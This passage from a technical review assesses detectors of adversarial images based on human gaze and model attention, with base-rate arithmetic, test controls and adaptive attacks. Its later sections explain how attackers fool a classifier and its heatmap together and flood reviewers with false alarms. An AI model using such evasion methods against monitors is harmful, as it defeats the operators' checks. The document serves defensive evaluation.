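Those gains suggest that misplaced attention may have caused some of the errors, but they do not prove it, because the gaze version also has extra layers to train, which could explain some of the improvement. The team's ablation study, which removes parts of the system in turn, does not test gaze from the wrong image. If mismatched gaze helped almost as much, the improvement would have little to do with where people looked.

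The dataset could also be used to test a gaze check, after some preparation. *EVA* (2026) reports that the recordings are not explicitly linked to the original CIFAR-10 test images, and matches them by comparing compact fingerprints of the pictures. A tester would also have to decide whether to attack the small originals or the enlarged versions that people saw.

How far a model's attention deviates from human gaze on a clean image also depends on the network. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) compared a convolutional network, a vision transformer and a newer design called Vision Mamba with recorded gaze on birds, chest X-rays and faces. All three were 84 to 88 percent accurate on the birds, but agreement with gaze varied with both the design and the kind of image. On the X-rays, one model's maps overlapped almost perfectly with gaze on two measures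 but had almost no linear correlation with it. A check based on correlation would therefore have flagged clean X-rays that a check based on overlap would have accepted.

The training method can also affect how closely a model's attention matches human gaze. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites work in which a vision transformer's attention resembled human gaze when the model was trained on unlabelled images, but not when it was trained on labelled ones in the usual way. A builder could choose a network whose attention stays close to human gaze on clean images. It is easier to raise the threshold until shortcuts no longer set off the alarm, but this lets more attacks through.

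### Unfamiliar inputs

A classifier must give every image one of the labels it was trained on. If it was trained only on animals and vehicles and receives a photograph of a house number, no part of the picture supports any of its labels, and its attention may fall anywhere. A person will look at the digits, so the mismatch between the classifier's attention and the person's gaze could be as large as under an attack.

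In the Atari study, Guo and colleagues compared the agents' attention with the human map on 100 late-game frames per game, taken from expert play at stages the agents had never reached. Agreement fell in Frostbite, where a polar bear had appeared, and in Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent attended to a familiar ladder and ignored a new enemy. Agreement rose in Seaquest and Ms. Pac-Man, where the late stages have more and faster objects but no new kinds. The team suspects that agreement rose because these frames were more dangerous, but says that this needs a controlled experiment.

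In Breakout, the correlation fell while the KL divergence hardly changed. KL probably stayed low because the agent still attended to the ball and paddle, so its attention map covered nearly everything people look at. The correlation may have fallen because the agent had not seen those arrangements of bricks before. A check based on KL might therefore raise fewer false alarms than one based on correlation when only the background is new.

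For image classifiers, the available numbers come from detectors that do not use gaze. Borji tested one on a classifier trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The detector measures the Mahalanobis distance, which is how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training classes, allowing for their normal spread. At a false positive rate of 5 percent, it flagged 98 percent of ordinary adversarial examples but also 70 percent of harmless house-number photographs, so an operator could not tell from a flag alone which kind of image had arrived.

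A second detector could help distinguish attacks from ordinary mistakes. Borji flagged images on which the classifier had low confidence, which caught 53 percent of the house numbers and none of the attacked images. An image with unusual features is thus more likely to be an attack if the classifier's confidence is high. These rates imply that 98 percent of the attacked images would have both unusual features and high confidence, compared with 17 to 47 percent of the house numbers. A gaze check might work better in such a combination than alone, although nobody appears to have tried it.

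Detectors of unfamiliar images can miss attacks. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020) tested such detectors on attacks that changed each pixel by at most 1 on a 0–255 scale, and the detectors mostly accepted the attacked images as normal. Borji's result could differ because of the detectors or the size of the perturbation.

### How many flags are attacks

Even a detector with good test results will mostly flag harmless images if attacks are rare. Let π be the share of inputs that are attacked, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate. The share of flags that are attacks, called the precision, is

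precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is attacked, and the detector catches 90 percent of attacks and flags 5 percent of clean inputs. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 are attacked, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 clean inputs. Only 90 of the 5,085 flagged inputs, or 1.8 percent, are attacks.

In a laboratory test with equal numbers of clean and attacked images, the same detector would have a precision of 95 percent. Its AUROC would be the same in both settings, because AUROC does not depend on how common attacks are. The detection rate is fixed at 90 percent throughout the table.

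| Attacked inputs | Precision at f = 5% | Precision at f = 1% | Precision at f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 67% | 91% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 48% | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 8.3% | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 0.9% | 8.3% |

A detection rate of 90 percent is optimistic for a gaze check. The more favourable of the two Aalborg analyses suggested a rate of about 40 percent, with a false positive rate of 1 percent. At those rates, if 1 input in 1,000 were an attack, about 4 in every 100 flagged inputs would be attacks.

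At that base rate, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.09 percent for half of the flags to be attacks. Confirming such a low rate takes a lot of data. Ten thousand clean images, nearly four times the number of X-rays in the REFLACX gaze dataset, would produce only about nine false alarms.

Stefan Axelsson made this argument about computer intrusion detection in 2000. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) finds that the field still has no clear idea how low a false alarm rate needs to be. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends reporting precision with the detection rate, and relating false positives to the amount of harmless traffic, so readers can see how much work the false alarms would cause.

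The false positive rate depends on which clean inputs the tester chose. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports figures from a different field, the detection of language-model agents that an attacker has taken over. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, but when 2 percent of cases were attacks, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. It flagged 12 percent of ordinary harmless cases and 39 percent of hard harmless ones. A gaze check tested only on sharp photographs of familiar objects could likewise perform much better in testing than in use.

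### What to do with a flag

If a system with a precision of 1.8 percent blocked every flagged image, it would reject about 55 harmless images for each attack it stopped. Sending flagged images to a person for review would be less disruptive. A filter that handles 10,000 images a day would send about 500 of them, and reviewing them at ten seconds each would take less than an hour and a half.

The reviewer should name the object before seeing the classifier's label or heatmap. If the two labels differ, the reviewer's can replace the classifier's. But the reviewer usually cannot see a perturbation, so changing the label from "nematode" to "flamingo" does not establish that anyone altered the picture. Establishing that requires other evidence, such as where the file came from or whether the same sender's images keep causing errors.

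A heatmap may help the reviewer afterwards. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of experiments with saliency maps, cites a study in which the maps helped people predict a model's errors more when an attack caused them than when they were ordinary mistakes. In other experiments, the maps looked almost identical for right and wrong predictions, and people could not use them to spot errors. The maps sometimes led people to accept wrong answers.

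How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens after an input is flagged. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) argues that, for fraudulent calls, more false alarms can be justified when a flag leads to phoning back before a large transfer than when it blocks a routine call. It also suggests checking only high-value decisions, where attacks are likely to make up a larger share of cases. A gaze check could likewise run only on images for which a wrong label would have serious consequences.

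### The case for a general alarm

An operator who needs correct labels may not care whether an attacker caused a wrong one. Suppose the classifier in the example above mislabels 10 percent of clean images, and the gaze check flags 20 percent of those errors but only 3.3 percent of the correctly labelled images. The false positive rate for attacks is still 5 percent. Of the 5,085 flagged images, 90 are attacks, about 2,000 are ordinary errors and about 3,000 are correctly labelled. The label would be wrong for 41 percent of flagged images, compared with about 10 percent of all images.

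The rates of 20 and 3.3 percent are invented for the example, since nobody appears to have measured them for a gaze check. A related system that uses no gaze provides some evidence. In *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang (2019) trained a second network to predict the errors of a network that steers a car. The second network received only the steering network's saliency maps and was meant to alert the driver when the steering angle was likely to be wrong by more than five degrees.

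On gentle turns, the second network caught 42 percent of these errors, compared with 18 percent for a version that received the camera images instead of the maps. On sharper turns the figures were 56 and 51 percent, and on the sharpest both versions caught 68 percent. Mohseni and colleagues call the results preliminary and do not report how many false alerts the driver would get. Still, on gentle turns the maps helped predict errors, whatever their cause.

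Whether flagging natural errors is a fault depends on the detector's purpose. *AdvCheck* (2023) describes a detector based on gradients inside the classifier. It flagged up to 97 percent of images that were misclassified without any attack, including some with simulated bad weather, because their gradients resembled those of adversarial examples. The paper counts this as a success, but every one of those flags would be a false lead for someone investigating attackers.

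A gaze check used as a general error alarm would still miss mistakes like the one in Ms. Pac-Man, where the attention was in the right place. To be worth adding, it would also have to find errors that the classifier's confidence does not reveal, because confidence requires no extra computation.

### Controls for a sound test

A test that compares attacked images only with clean, correctly labelled ones cannot show whether the detector responds to attacks or to errors. It needs at least four further groups of images:

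1. Natural errors. The best comparison matches the false labels. Flamingos that the classifier calls egrets without an attack should stand beside flamingos that an attack has turned into egrets. Since the model map is drawn for the predicted class, this keeps the class the same.

2. Blurred and noisy images. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) found that different distortions impaired models to very different degrees, while human accuracy was steadier, so a single type of blur is not enough. Testers should record new gaze for these images, because blur also changes where people look. One set should contain random noise exactly as large as each image's adversarial perturbation, a control that Borji used for his much larger perturbations.

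3. Unfamiliar classes. These should include objects that resemble a known class as well as ones that do not, such as an unknown wading bird and a house number.

4. Attacked inputs that failed to fool the model. Here the perturbation is present but the label is still correct. High scores would suggest that the detector responds to the noise and not to a changed decision. The testers should decide beforehand whether such a flag counts as a catch or a false alarm. The detector of hijacked agents flagged 22 percent of failed attacks, nearly twice its rate for ordinary harmless cases.

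The clean images should also include some that break a likely shortcut, such as flamingos on grass.

Testers should publish the flag rate for each group separately, with its uncertainty. If the detector flags 20 of 100 natural errors, the true rate could easily be between 13 and 29 percent. A detector that flags 90 percent of attacked images and 85 percent of natural errors is detecting errors in general, even if its AUROC against correctly labelled photographs is high. If it flagged the same share of attacked images but only 10 percent of natural errors, it would be detecting something specific to attacks.

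## Working detectors that watch the model's attention without gaze data

Several teams have built detectors that track a model's attention without gaze data, and most have published error rates. Instead of a human gaze map, these detectors use the classifier's label for a modified copy of the image, its response to added noise, or its attention on a repaired copy. The results don't test gaze directly, but they show how much a change in attention can reveal when the detector has a better reference than a human gaze map. Much of the evidence is old, since the tests from 2017 to 2023 used convolutional networks designed between 2012 and 2015, and the later tests used classifiers that are still several years behind current vision models.

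### Checking the label against the heatmap

Ye and colleagues add the heatmap to the picture and check whether the label survives:

1. Classify the picture and compute its Grad-CAM map for the predicted class.
2. Blend the map into the picture in a proportion θ.
3. Classify the blend, and flag the picture if the label has changed.

On a clean photograph, the map should emphasise the object and confirm the label. On an attacked one, they expect the map to emphasise something else and the false label to no longer hold. They tested this on ImageNet against the fast gradient sign method and the Carlini and Wagner (C&W) attack, which searches for a small perturbation by balancing its size against its success in fooling the model.

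The heatmap alone worked badly. With ResNet-50 and θ = 0.5, the detector flagged 83.3 percent of the fast gradient sign images but also 76.3 percent of the clean ones. The team therefore combined it with one of two simple changes to the picture, either swapping the red and blue channels or subtracting average brightness. The results for VGG16, in percent, show what each part contributes:

| Change to the picture | Clean images flagged | Fast gradient sign detected | C&W detected |
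|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap, θ = 0.1 | 5.2 | 18.4 | 30.4 |
| Heatmap, θ = 0.5 | 30.5 | 68.4 | 76.8 |
| Colour swap | 5.2 | 70.7 | 53.6 |
| Colour swap and heatmap, θ = 0.1 | 5.7 | 69.5 | 47.8 |
| Brightness | 6.3 | 82.8 | 63.8 |
| Brightness and heatmap, θ = 0.1 | 6.3 | 82.8 | 69.6 |

Most of the detection comes from changing the colours or brightness, which presumably disrupts the perturbation. Adding the heatmap to the brightness change catches 5.8 percent more of the C&W images and no more of the others. Adding it to the colour swap makes the detector slightly worse. The detection rate for C&W never exceeds 79.7 percent in the paper's tables, although the paper claims rates above 80 percent for all the attacks. Ye and colleagues did not run an adaptive attack, but they point out that an attacker who knew about the colour swap could compute the perturbation in the swapped colours.

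Nguyen, Georgiev and colleagues (2017), in *Where Classification Fails, Interpretation Rises*, started from the opposite observation, that the attention map looks much the same before and after an attack. Their detector has three networks. The first classifies the picture. The second produces a mask of the pixels that matter most to the classifier, measured by how much its loss rises when noise replaces them. The third tries to name the object from the mask alone. The detector flags the picture if the two labels differ, for example if the picture is labelled "truck" and the mask "dog".

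They tested the detector on CIFAR-10 with AlexNet, a network from 2012. After a fast gradient sign attack, 86.3 percent of the masks kept their original label, and after a C&W attack, 99.7 percent did. The detector caught 87.8 percent of the fast gradient sign images, 86.0 percent of the C&W images, and 96.0 percent of the images from an attack that changes a few selected pixels.

The detector also wrongly flagged 38.6 percent of the clean pictures. The weak part was the network that labels the masks, which was right only 60 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for the picture classifier. When the team removed every picture whose clean mask had received a wrong label, the detector made no mistakes. But a defender can't do this, because it requires knowing the correct label. The paper reports no test against an adaptive attacker.

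The two papers need not contradict each other about whether attacks move attention. Grad-CAM uses the attacked classifier's own gradients for the false class, while Nguyen and colleagues take the mask from a separate network that the attacker did not target. A gaze check that used such a mask would probably miss the attack. Nguyen and colleagues' detector can still catch it because it compares the label with what the mask looks like, rather than comparing the mask's position with human gaze.

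### Probing the picture with noise

Random noise and an adversarial perturbation can be equally strong and still affect a network differently. Tan, Renkhoff and colleagues (2023), in *NoiseCAM*, use this difference in two detectors for VGG-16. The simpler one measures how far the Grad-CAM map moves:

1. Compress the picture so that it keeps 99 percent of its information, and treat what is lost as its noise.
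2. Make at least 50 copies of the compressed picture, each with random noise of the same average and spread.
3. Measure how far this random noise moves the map in one sensitive late layer.
4. Flag the original picture if its own map has moved clearly further.

The comparison with random noise is a sensible control, but how far the maps moved was an unreliable guide. When Tan and colleagues rescaled successful perturbations, the maps moved further at a quarter of the original strength than at two or four times that strength.

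Their other detector, NoiseCAM itself, subtracts one kind of heatmap from another:

M_noise(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ [wₖ − max(0, gₖ(i, j))] · Aₖ(i, j))

As in Grad-CAM, Aₖ is a feature map and gₖ is the gradient of the class score at each place in it. The weight wₖ applies to the whole feature map, so it also keeps activity that the perturbation caused. The gradient weights vary across the map and keep mostly the fine detail that supports the class. Subtracting them should leave the perturbation. The detector then groups neighbouring points in the result and flags the picture if there are more than three groups.

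The team attacked 5,000 ImageNet photographs with DLFuzz, which found an adversarial version for 48 percent of them. NoiseCAM caught more attacks than the simpler detector and was more accurate overall, but it also raised more false alarms. The paper shows the rates only in a chart and does not test attacks designed to evade detection.

NoiseCAM takes its map from the third of VGG-16's 13 convolutional layers. Filters that early in a network respond mostly to edges and textures, so the map shows where the perturbation disturbs the network, not which object the label depends on. Comparing the map with human gaze would therefore be of little use.

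Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues (2024), in *PASA*, add the noise themselves and measure how the network responds. They map attention with integrated gradients, a method that starts from a neutral baseline picture u, moves towards the real picture x in small steps, and adds up the gradients along the way. Pixel i receives the score

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − uᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂F(u + α(x − u))/∂xᵢ dα

where F is the network's output for the class. The scores of all pixels add up to the difference between the outputs for x and u. The detector then computes two numbers for each picture, using random noise η:

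δ₁ = ‖Z(x + η) − Z(x)‖₁

δ₂ = ‖IG(x + η) − IG(x)‖₁

Z stands for the network's class scores before it turns them into probabilities. δ₁ measures how much the prediction changes, and δ₂ measures how much the attention map changes. The thresholds come from 5,000 clean pictures.

On MNIST, a collection of small handwritten digits, noise changes the model's response to attacked pictures more than to clean ones. On the photographs in CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, it changes the response to clean pictures more, so an unusually small change is the warning sign. Bhusal and colleagues suggest that clean photographs lie close to the boundaries between classes, where strong noise easily pushes them across, while attacked ones lie far from anything in the training data, where noise has little effect on them.

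The results vary a great deal with the attack. These are for ResNet on ImageNet, with the perturbation size in steps out of 255:

| Attack | ε | AUROC | Detected at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 8 | 0.65 | 3.9% |
| Fast gradient sign | 64 | 0.95 | 55.1% |
| PGD | 8 | 0.97 | 99.1% |
| BIM | 8 | 0.37 | 14.7% |
| BIM | 64 | 0.62 | 58.8% |
| C&W | 38 | 0.95 | 75.2% |

BIM is nearly the same attack as PGD, but it starts from the clean picture instead of a random point near it, and in this test it took 10 steps instead of 40. At ε = 8, the detector catches almost every PGD image but only 14.7 percent of BIM images, and its AUROC on BIM is 0.37, which is worse than guessing. So a few BIM images stand out clearly, while most of the others score as more normal than clean photographs.

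Bhusal and colleagues call the detector unsupervised because its thresholds depend only on clean pictures. However, they tried several noise strengths and kept the one that detected attacks best, so the design did use knowledge of attacks. The paper also describes the final decision in two ways. In one description, a picture counts as adversarial if either number falls outside its threshold, and in the other, only if both do. Anyone rebuilding the detector would have to check the published code, because the choice affects the false positive rate.

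Attention adds information here that the prediction alone does not provide. On ImageNet, δ₁ and δ₂ together significantly outperformed either one alone. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet, δ₂ alone was almost as good as the pair. ML-LOO, an older detector that measures how widely the attention scores are spread, did poorly in the same comparison. The version trained only on clean images had an average AUROC of 0.90 on MNIST, but 0.51 on CIFAR-10 with VGG and 0.47 on ImageNet with ResNet.

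On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet, Bhusal and colleagues also tested PASA against adaptive attackers, who know about the detector and try to evade it. PASA's AUROC was 0.98 against ordinary PGD. It fell to 0.75 when the attacker also kept the attention map close to that of the clean picture, and to 0.76 when the attacker kept the class scores close instead. Doing both lowered it to 0.69 and still fooled the classifier every time, although each picture took 28 seconds to compute instead of 0.065. PASA also does poorly against some attacks that aren't designed to evade it. Its AUROC was 0.59 against a version of PGD that limits the total size of the perturbation instead of the change per pixel, and Bhusal and colleagues say that it doesn't work directly on adversarial patches.

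### Comparing the picture with a repaired copy

The defender does not have the clean original, so Sun, Nwodo and colleagues (2024), in *ViTGuard*, make an approximate copy of it to compare with the received picture. Their detector is for vision transformers and uses a masked autoencoder, a network that learns from clean images to fill in hidden patches:

1. Hide a random half of the patches and let the autoencoder repaint them from the other half.
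2. Run the classifier on the received picture x′ and on the repaired copy r.
3. For both, compute by attention rollout how much weight the class token gives to each patch.
4. Flag the picture if the distance ‖a(x′) − a(r)‖₂ between the two lists of weights exceeds a threshold set on clean images.

Attention rollout doesn't take the predicted class into account, but this matters less here than in a comparison with human gaze, because the detector only has to detect that the map has changed.

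A companion detector compares the class token's own numbers instead of its attention. Sun and colleagues tested both against nine attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of 64-by-64-pixel pictures in 200 classes. The table gives AUROCs on Tiny-ImageNet for two classifiers, which cut the picture into patches of 16 or 32 pixels a side:

| Attack | Attention, 16 | Class token, 16 | Attention, 32 | Class token, 32 |
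|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| C&W | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| PGD computed on a ResNet | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Adversarial patches (Patch-Fool) | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.88 |

Attention is most useful against patches. This fits the finding in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2021) that an adversarial patch attracts a vision transformer's attention, while a ResNet's gradient maps look similar with and without the patch. Attention is least useful against C&W, perhaps because the perturbations are so small. The smallest perturbations also barely changed the Grad-CAM maps that Lorenz and colleagues measured. The two detectors miss different attacks, so the team also proposes rejecting a picture when either detector flags it.

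For patch attacks, Sun and colleagues ran the repair twice so that the autoencoder repainted every patch of the image. A real defender doesn't know which attack to expect, so they would have to do this for every picture. The second pass takes extra time, but in preliminary tests on other attacks it slightly improved the AUROC. Sun and colleagues also designed an adaptive attack and report that ViTGuard is robust to it.

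These figures are much better than any plausible estimate for a gaze check, but the detector uses a different kind of signal. The team picked the layer that best detected the fast gradient sign method, and on Tiny-ImageNet this was the second of twelve. Attention that early in the network can hardly show which object the final label depends on. As with NoiseCAM, the detector seems to pick up a disturbance in the network's processing, which need not be anywhere a person would find odd.

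*PROTEGO* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates with attention maps that attacks change where a vision transformer attends, but its detector doesn't use the maps. The detector is a single linear layer that takes the transformer's internal features as input and is trained to tell clean pictures from attacked ones. On ImageNet, its AUROC was above 0.95 for each of six attacks, including PGD, C&W and a patch attack. Wu and colleagues state that it also withstands both adaptive attacks and previously unseen ones. They point out that vision transformers are components of models that handle both text and images, though the three networks they tested are ordinary classifiers.

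The ViTGuard and PASA tests attacked only clean images that the classifier had labelled correctly, and PASA's clean comparison images were all correctly labelled too. Neither set of results therefore shows how often the detector would flag a clean image that the classifier had mislabelled. Even without such mistakes, if 1 input in 1,000 were a C&W attack and PASA were set to a 1 percent false positive rate, only about 7 of every 100 images it flagged would be attacks.

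### References that come from people

The detector closest in spirit to the gaze check uses human knowledge instead of gaze data. In *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, Tao and colleagues (2018) looked for the neurons in a face recognition network that correspond to features people can name, such as the eyes and the nose. They then built a second version of the network that relies more on those neurons. The detector flags a photograph when the two versions disagree about whose face it shows.

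This design can catch attacks that a gaze check would miss. Suppose an attack makes the model mistake one actor for another while its attention stays on the eyes. The attention map then matches human gaze, so the gaze deviation score is low. But if the neurons for eyes and nose still support the first actor, the two versions of the network will output different names. People contribute only a list of features, drawn up once, so the system needs no eye tracker or gaze prediction model when it runs.

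The list of attributes is also the method's main drawback. Ye and colleagues object to the effort of defining them, and Bhusal and colleagues note that the method is limited to face recognition. Faces all have the same parts in the same arrangement, but a classifier for ImageNet's 1,000 classes would need different attributes for different objects, such as beaks and necks for flamingos and wheels for trucks. The second version of the network is also still part of the model under attack, and a later attack that took the detector into account defeated it.

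McCoppin and colleagues would leave the judgement to an analyst who sees the explanation, but their prototype produced no detection rates. The detectors above suggest which explanations an analyst could read. The masks of Nguyen and colleagues look so similar before and after an attack that a person would learn little from them. NoiseCAM's output is easier to read because, in the published example, it is blank for the clean picture and the one with random noise, but speckled for the adversarial one. Integrated gradients fall in between. Their positive scores spread over more pixels on attacked images, but in an example from the PASA paper, the map of a truck after the adaptive attack looks much like the map of the untouched truck.

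Published examples make all these methods look better than they are, because they print the clean and attacked maps side by side. An analyst sees only one map and has to judge it from memory of normal maps. A fair experiment would show people single pictures, some attacked and some naturally misclassified, each with the model's wrong label, and give only half of the participants the heatmap. Since both groups could see that the label was wrong, any advantage of the heatmap group would be due to the heatmap.

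### What a human reference would add and what it would cost

The detectors that don't use human knowledge compare two signals that both come from the model under attack or from software trained alongside it. This makes them vulnerable to an attacker who has a copy of everything, because the attacker can use gradients to change the label while keeping the two signals in agreement. The adaptive attacks on PASA worked this way. An attacker can't compute gradients through live human gaze, as they could through a gaze prediction model.

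Comparing a model's attention on the received picture and on the repaired copy also cannot reveal a fault that affects both. If a classifier recognises flamingos by the water, it attends to the water in both pictures, and the distance between the two attention maps stays small. The same may be true of the objects that Jiang and colleagues added to the background of a picture. An autoencoder given half of a ping-pong ball will probably fill in the other half, and the classifier will still rely on the ball. A person asked to name the main subject will look mostly at the dog, so the human map could expose a problem that a repaired copy would preserve.

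But this insensitivity to peculiarities in the model's attention also keeps false alarms down. ViTGuard compares a classifier with itself, so those peculiarities largely cancel out. When the reference is human gaze, each one counts as a mismatch, on clean images as well as attacked ones.

Several of ViTGuard's attention scores reached an AUROC of about 0.99. By the normal-distribution estimate used earlier for the Aalborg data, a gaze check with an assumed spread of 0.15 would match that only if attacks lowered the correlation with gaze by an average of 2.33 × 0.15 × √2 ≈ 0.49. In the analysis by Muddamsetty and colleagues, Grad-CAM's correlation with gaze on clean photographs was only 0.27, so the maps for attacked photographs would have to average about −0.22. The largest average drop in that analysis was 0.06. With a drop of that size, even an AUROC of 0.90 would require a spread of about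 0.03, so the classifier's agreement with people would have to be almost the same on every clean photograph.

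## Testing against an attacker who knows the detector

No published work appears to have tested a gaze check against an adaptive attacker. The closest experiments attacked a classifier and its heatmap together, keeping the heatmap close to the one for the clean picture. None of them compared the heatmap with human gaze, so their results apply to a gaze check only by inference, but most of them suggest that an adaptive attacker could evade one.

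### Why static results say little

A static attack targets only the classifier. If it also moves the model's attention off the flamingo, the attacker had no reason to prevent that side effect. Many perturbations within the same ε can produce a wrong label, and the attacker needs only one that the detector accepts, but a static test checks only the one that the attack happened to find.

Even an attacker who can only keep trying has a much better chance of evading the detector than one who tries once. If the detector catches each attempt on a picture with probability d, and the attempts are independent, it catches all k attempts with probability dᵏ. For d = 0.9, that probability is 48 percent after 7 attempts and 7 percent after 25. Real attempts on one picture are probably not independent, which would slow this attacker down, but an attacker who knows the detector doesn't have to rely on chance.

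*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is completely specified, by an attacker who uses knowledge of the defence and is limited only by the stated threat model. Tests with adaptive attacks have become common, but many are weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined thirteen defences from leading conferences. Almost all had been tested with adaptive attacks, yet the team circumvented all thirteen defences and substantially reduced the accuracy claimed in the original papers. Developers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

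### What a fair test states

A reader can judge an adaptive test of a gaze check only if the testers report four things.

1. What the attacker knows. The thirteen defences all claimed to withstand a white-box attacker, who has the network's design, its parameters and any other necessary information. For a gaze check, this includes the mapping method, the measure of mismatch, the threshold and any gaze prediction model. With live gaze the attacker lacks the operator's fixations, so the testers should state how well the attacker can guess them.

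2. The permitted change. The testers should fix ε, and the way they measure it, before the test.

3. The joint goal. An altered picture x′ counts as a success for the attacker only if

   f(x′) ≠ y, S(x′) ≤ t and ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

   where f is the classifier, y the correct label, S the gaze deviation score and t the threshold. A picture that fools the classifier but sets off the detector is a failed attack.

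4. The success rate. This is the share of pictures on which the attacker reaches the joint goal, at a stated false positive rate. If the testers run several attacks, they should count a picture as lost when any of them succeeds, as *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends. Suppose that one attack succeeds on 40 of 100 pictures and another on 35, with 15 in common. The success rate is 60 percent.

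An AUROC cannot replace this rate, because a single AUROC gives no useful bound on how often an attacker would succeed. When Tramèr compared published detectors with robust classifiers, he therefore concentrated on detectors with error rates reported at a fixed threshold.

The test also needs a strong attack. Tramèr and colleagues advise testers to attack the whole system where possible and to start with the simplest attack. They also warn that the quantity an attack maximises must correspond to success, since otherwise the attack can maximise it and still fail. They conclude that no automatic tool can do this work. They found that many detectors fail when the attacker makes the model's internal features for the altered picture match those of a real picture from another class. Grad-CAM computes its map from such features, so if a flamingo picture were altered to match an ordinary egret photograph,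 Grad-CAM would presumably produce the egret photograph's map.

Sometimes the reported results are enough to show that the attack was too weak. Tramèr describes a detector for handwritten digits that reportedly missed at most 5 percent of adaptive attacks, at a false positive rate of up to 20 percent. The permitted perturbation was much larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest example of a different digit. An attacker allowed changes that large could turn one digit into another, which no detector could recognise as tampering.

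### Attacks on the classifier and its heatmap together

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, tested whether one perturbation could produce both a chosen wrong label and a chosen heatmap. Their attacker had full access to the classifier and the method that produced the heatmaps. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly, and picked the wrong labels at random. They report a perturbation budget of ε = 0.031 for the ordinary attack, or about 8 levels on the 0–255 pixel scale.

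The table shows their results for ResNet-50. Each distance is the average difference per pixel between the heatmaps of the attacked and clean pictures, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Mapping method | Success of the joint attack | Distance, ordinary attack | Distance, joint attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the output | 100% | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| CAM, the forerunner of Grad-CAM | 100% | 0.22 | 0.05 |
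| MASK, which searches for the most informative pixels | 98% | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| RTS, a network trained to draw the map | 100% | 0.22 | 0.01 |

The success rates measure only how often the classifier gave the chosen wrong label. In a separate test against Grad-CAM, the joint attack again succeeded every time, and the distance fell from 0.22 to 0.07. The team repeated the experiment on a competition-winning classifier for skin lesions. On a scale where 1 means identical, the areas highlighted before and after the attack overlapped by more than 0.62 with every mapping method.

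These distances are between two model maps, but they also limit the gaze deviation score if it uses the same measure. The average difference per pixel obeys the triangle inequality, so if the perturbation leaves human gaze unchanged,

D(M(x′), H) ≤ D(M(x), H) + D(M(x′), M(x))

With such a measure, the attacked picture's score can exceed the clean one's by no more than the distance the map has moved. An attacker who moves the map only slightly therefore keeps the score close to its clean value, which normally has to be below the threshold. The KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality, so it gives no such guarantee, but it can also stay low when the map shifts slightly. In the earlier example with four regions, a joint attack might shift the map only from (0.55, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15) to (0.52, 0.18, 0.15, 0.15). The KL divergence from gaze would then rise from 0.05 to 0.07 nats, far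 below the threshold of 0.40.

Besides keeping the map unchanged, the attacker can make it match a chosen target. Zhang and colleagues used random rectangles and circles as target maps, and the attack produced the wrong label at least 99 percent of the time. With CAM, the attacked map was an average distance of 0.04 from the target and 0.50 from the clean map. An attacker could therefore center the map on the bird and get a lower score than the clean photograph.

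They attribute this to a classifier and its mapping method being only partly aligned. Each method describes one aspect of what the network does, such as its gradients or its late feature maps, so the attacker only has to keep that aspect looking normal. Maps from other methods often still change. CAM maps of pictures made to fool the gradient method were at a distance of 0.24 from the clean maps, about the same as for an ordinary attack.

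The experiments also show how a weak test could make a detector wrongly appear robust. The team's standard optimiser was often ineffective at first. With the gradient method, this was because the map's own gradient is zero in standard networks, so the optimiser had no direction to follow.

Keeping the mapping method secret may not help much. In *Unveiling Vulnerabilities in Interpretable Deep Learning Systems with Query-Efficient Black-box Attacks*, Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues (2023) gave the attacker no access to the mapping method. The attacker prepared pictures on a different network and could use the target classifier only by submitting pictures and reading the output. With ε = 8 steps, the attack changed the label on 99 to 100 percent of 1,000 photographs, after about 190 to 210 queries on average. The team tested only CAM and showed the similarity of the maps in charts and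 examples.

Adding a second detector doesn't guarantee protection either. Zhang and colleagues added feature squeezing, which compares the classifier's outputs for a picture and a simplified copy. One version, which smooths the picture, caught 98.6 percent of the joint attacks on MASK. When the team redesigned the attacks to account for feature squeezing as well, the smoothing version caught 16.5 percent, and the overlap between the clean and attacked maps fell only from 0.65 to 0.61.

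An attacker might also want the opposite, which is to misplace the map while keeping the label correct. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) altered 100 ImageNet photographs for each of six mapping methods, again with full access to the network. The alterations could make the map of a dog photograph look like that of a cat photograph. They never changed the predicted class, and they typically changed the network's output by only about 0.001. The six methods did not include Grad-CAM.

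An attacker could also deliberately trigger false alarms in a gaze check, flooding reviewers with harmless, correctly labelled pictures until they raised the threshold or stopped paying attention. An adaptive test should therefore also report how far an attacker can increase the false positive rate.

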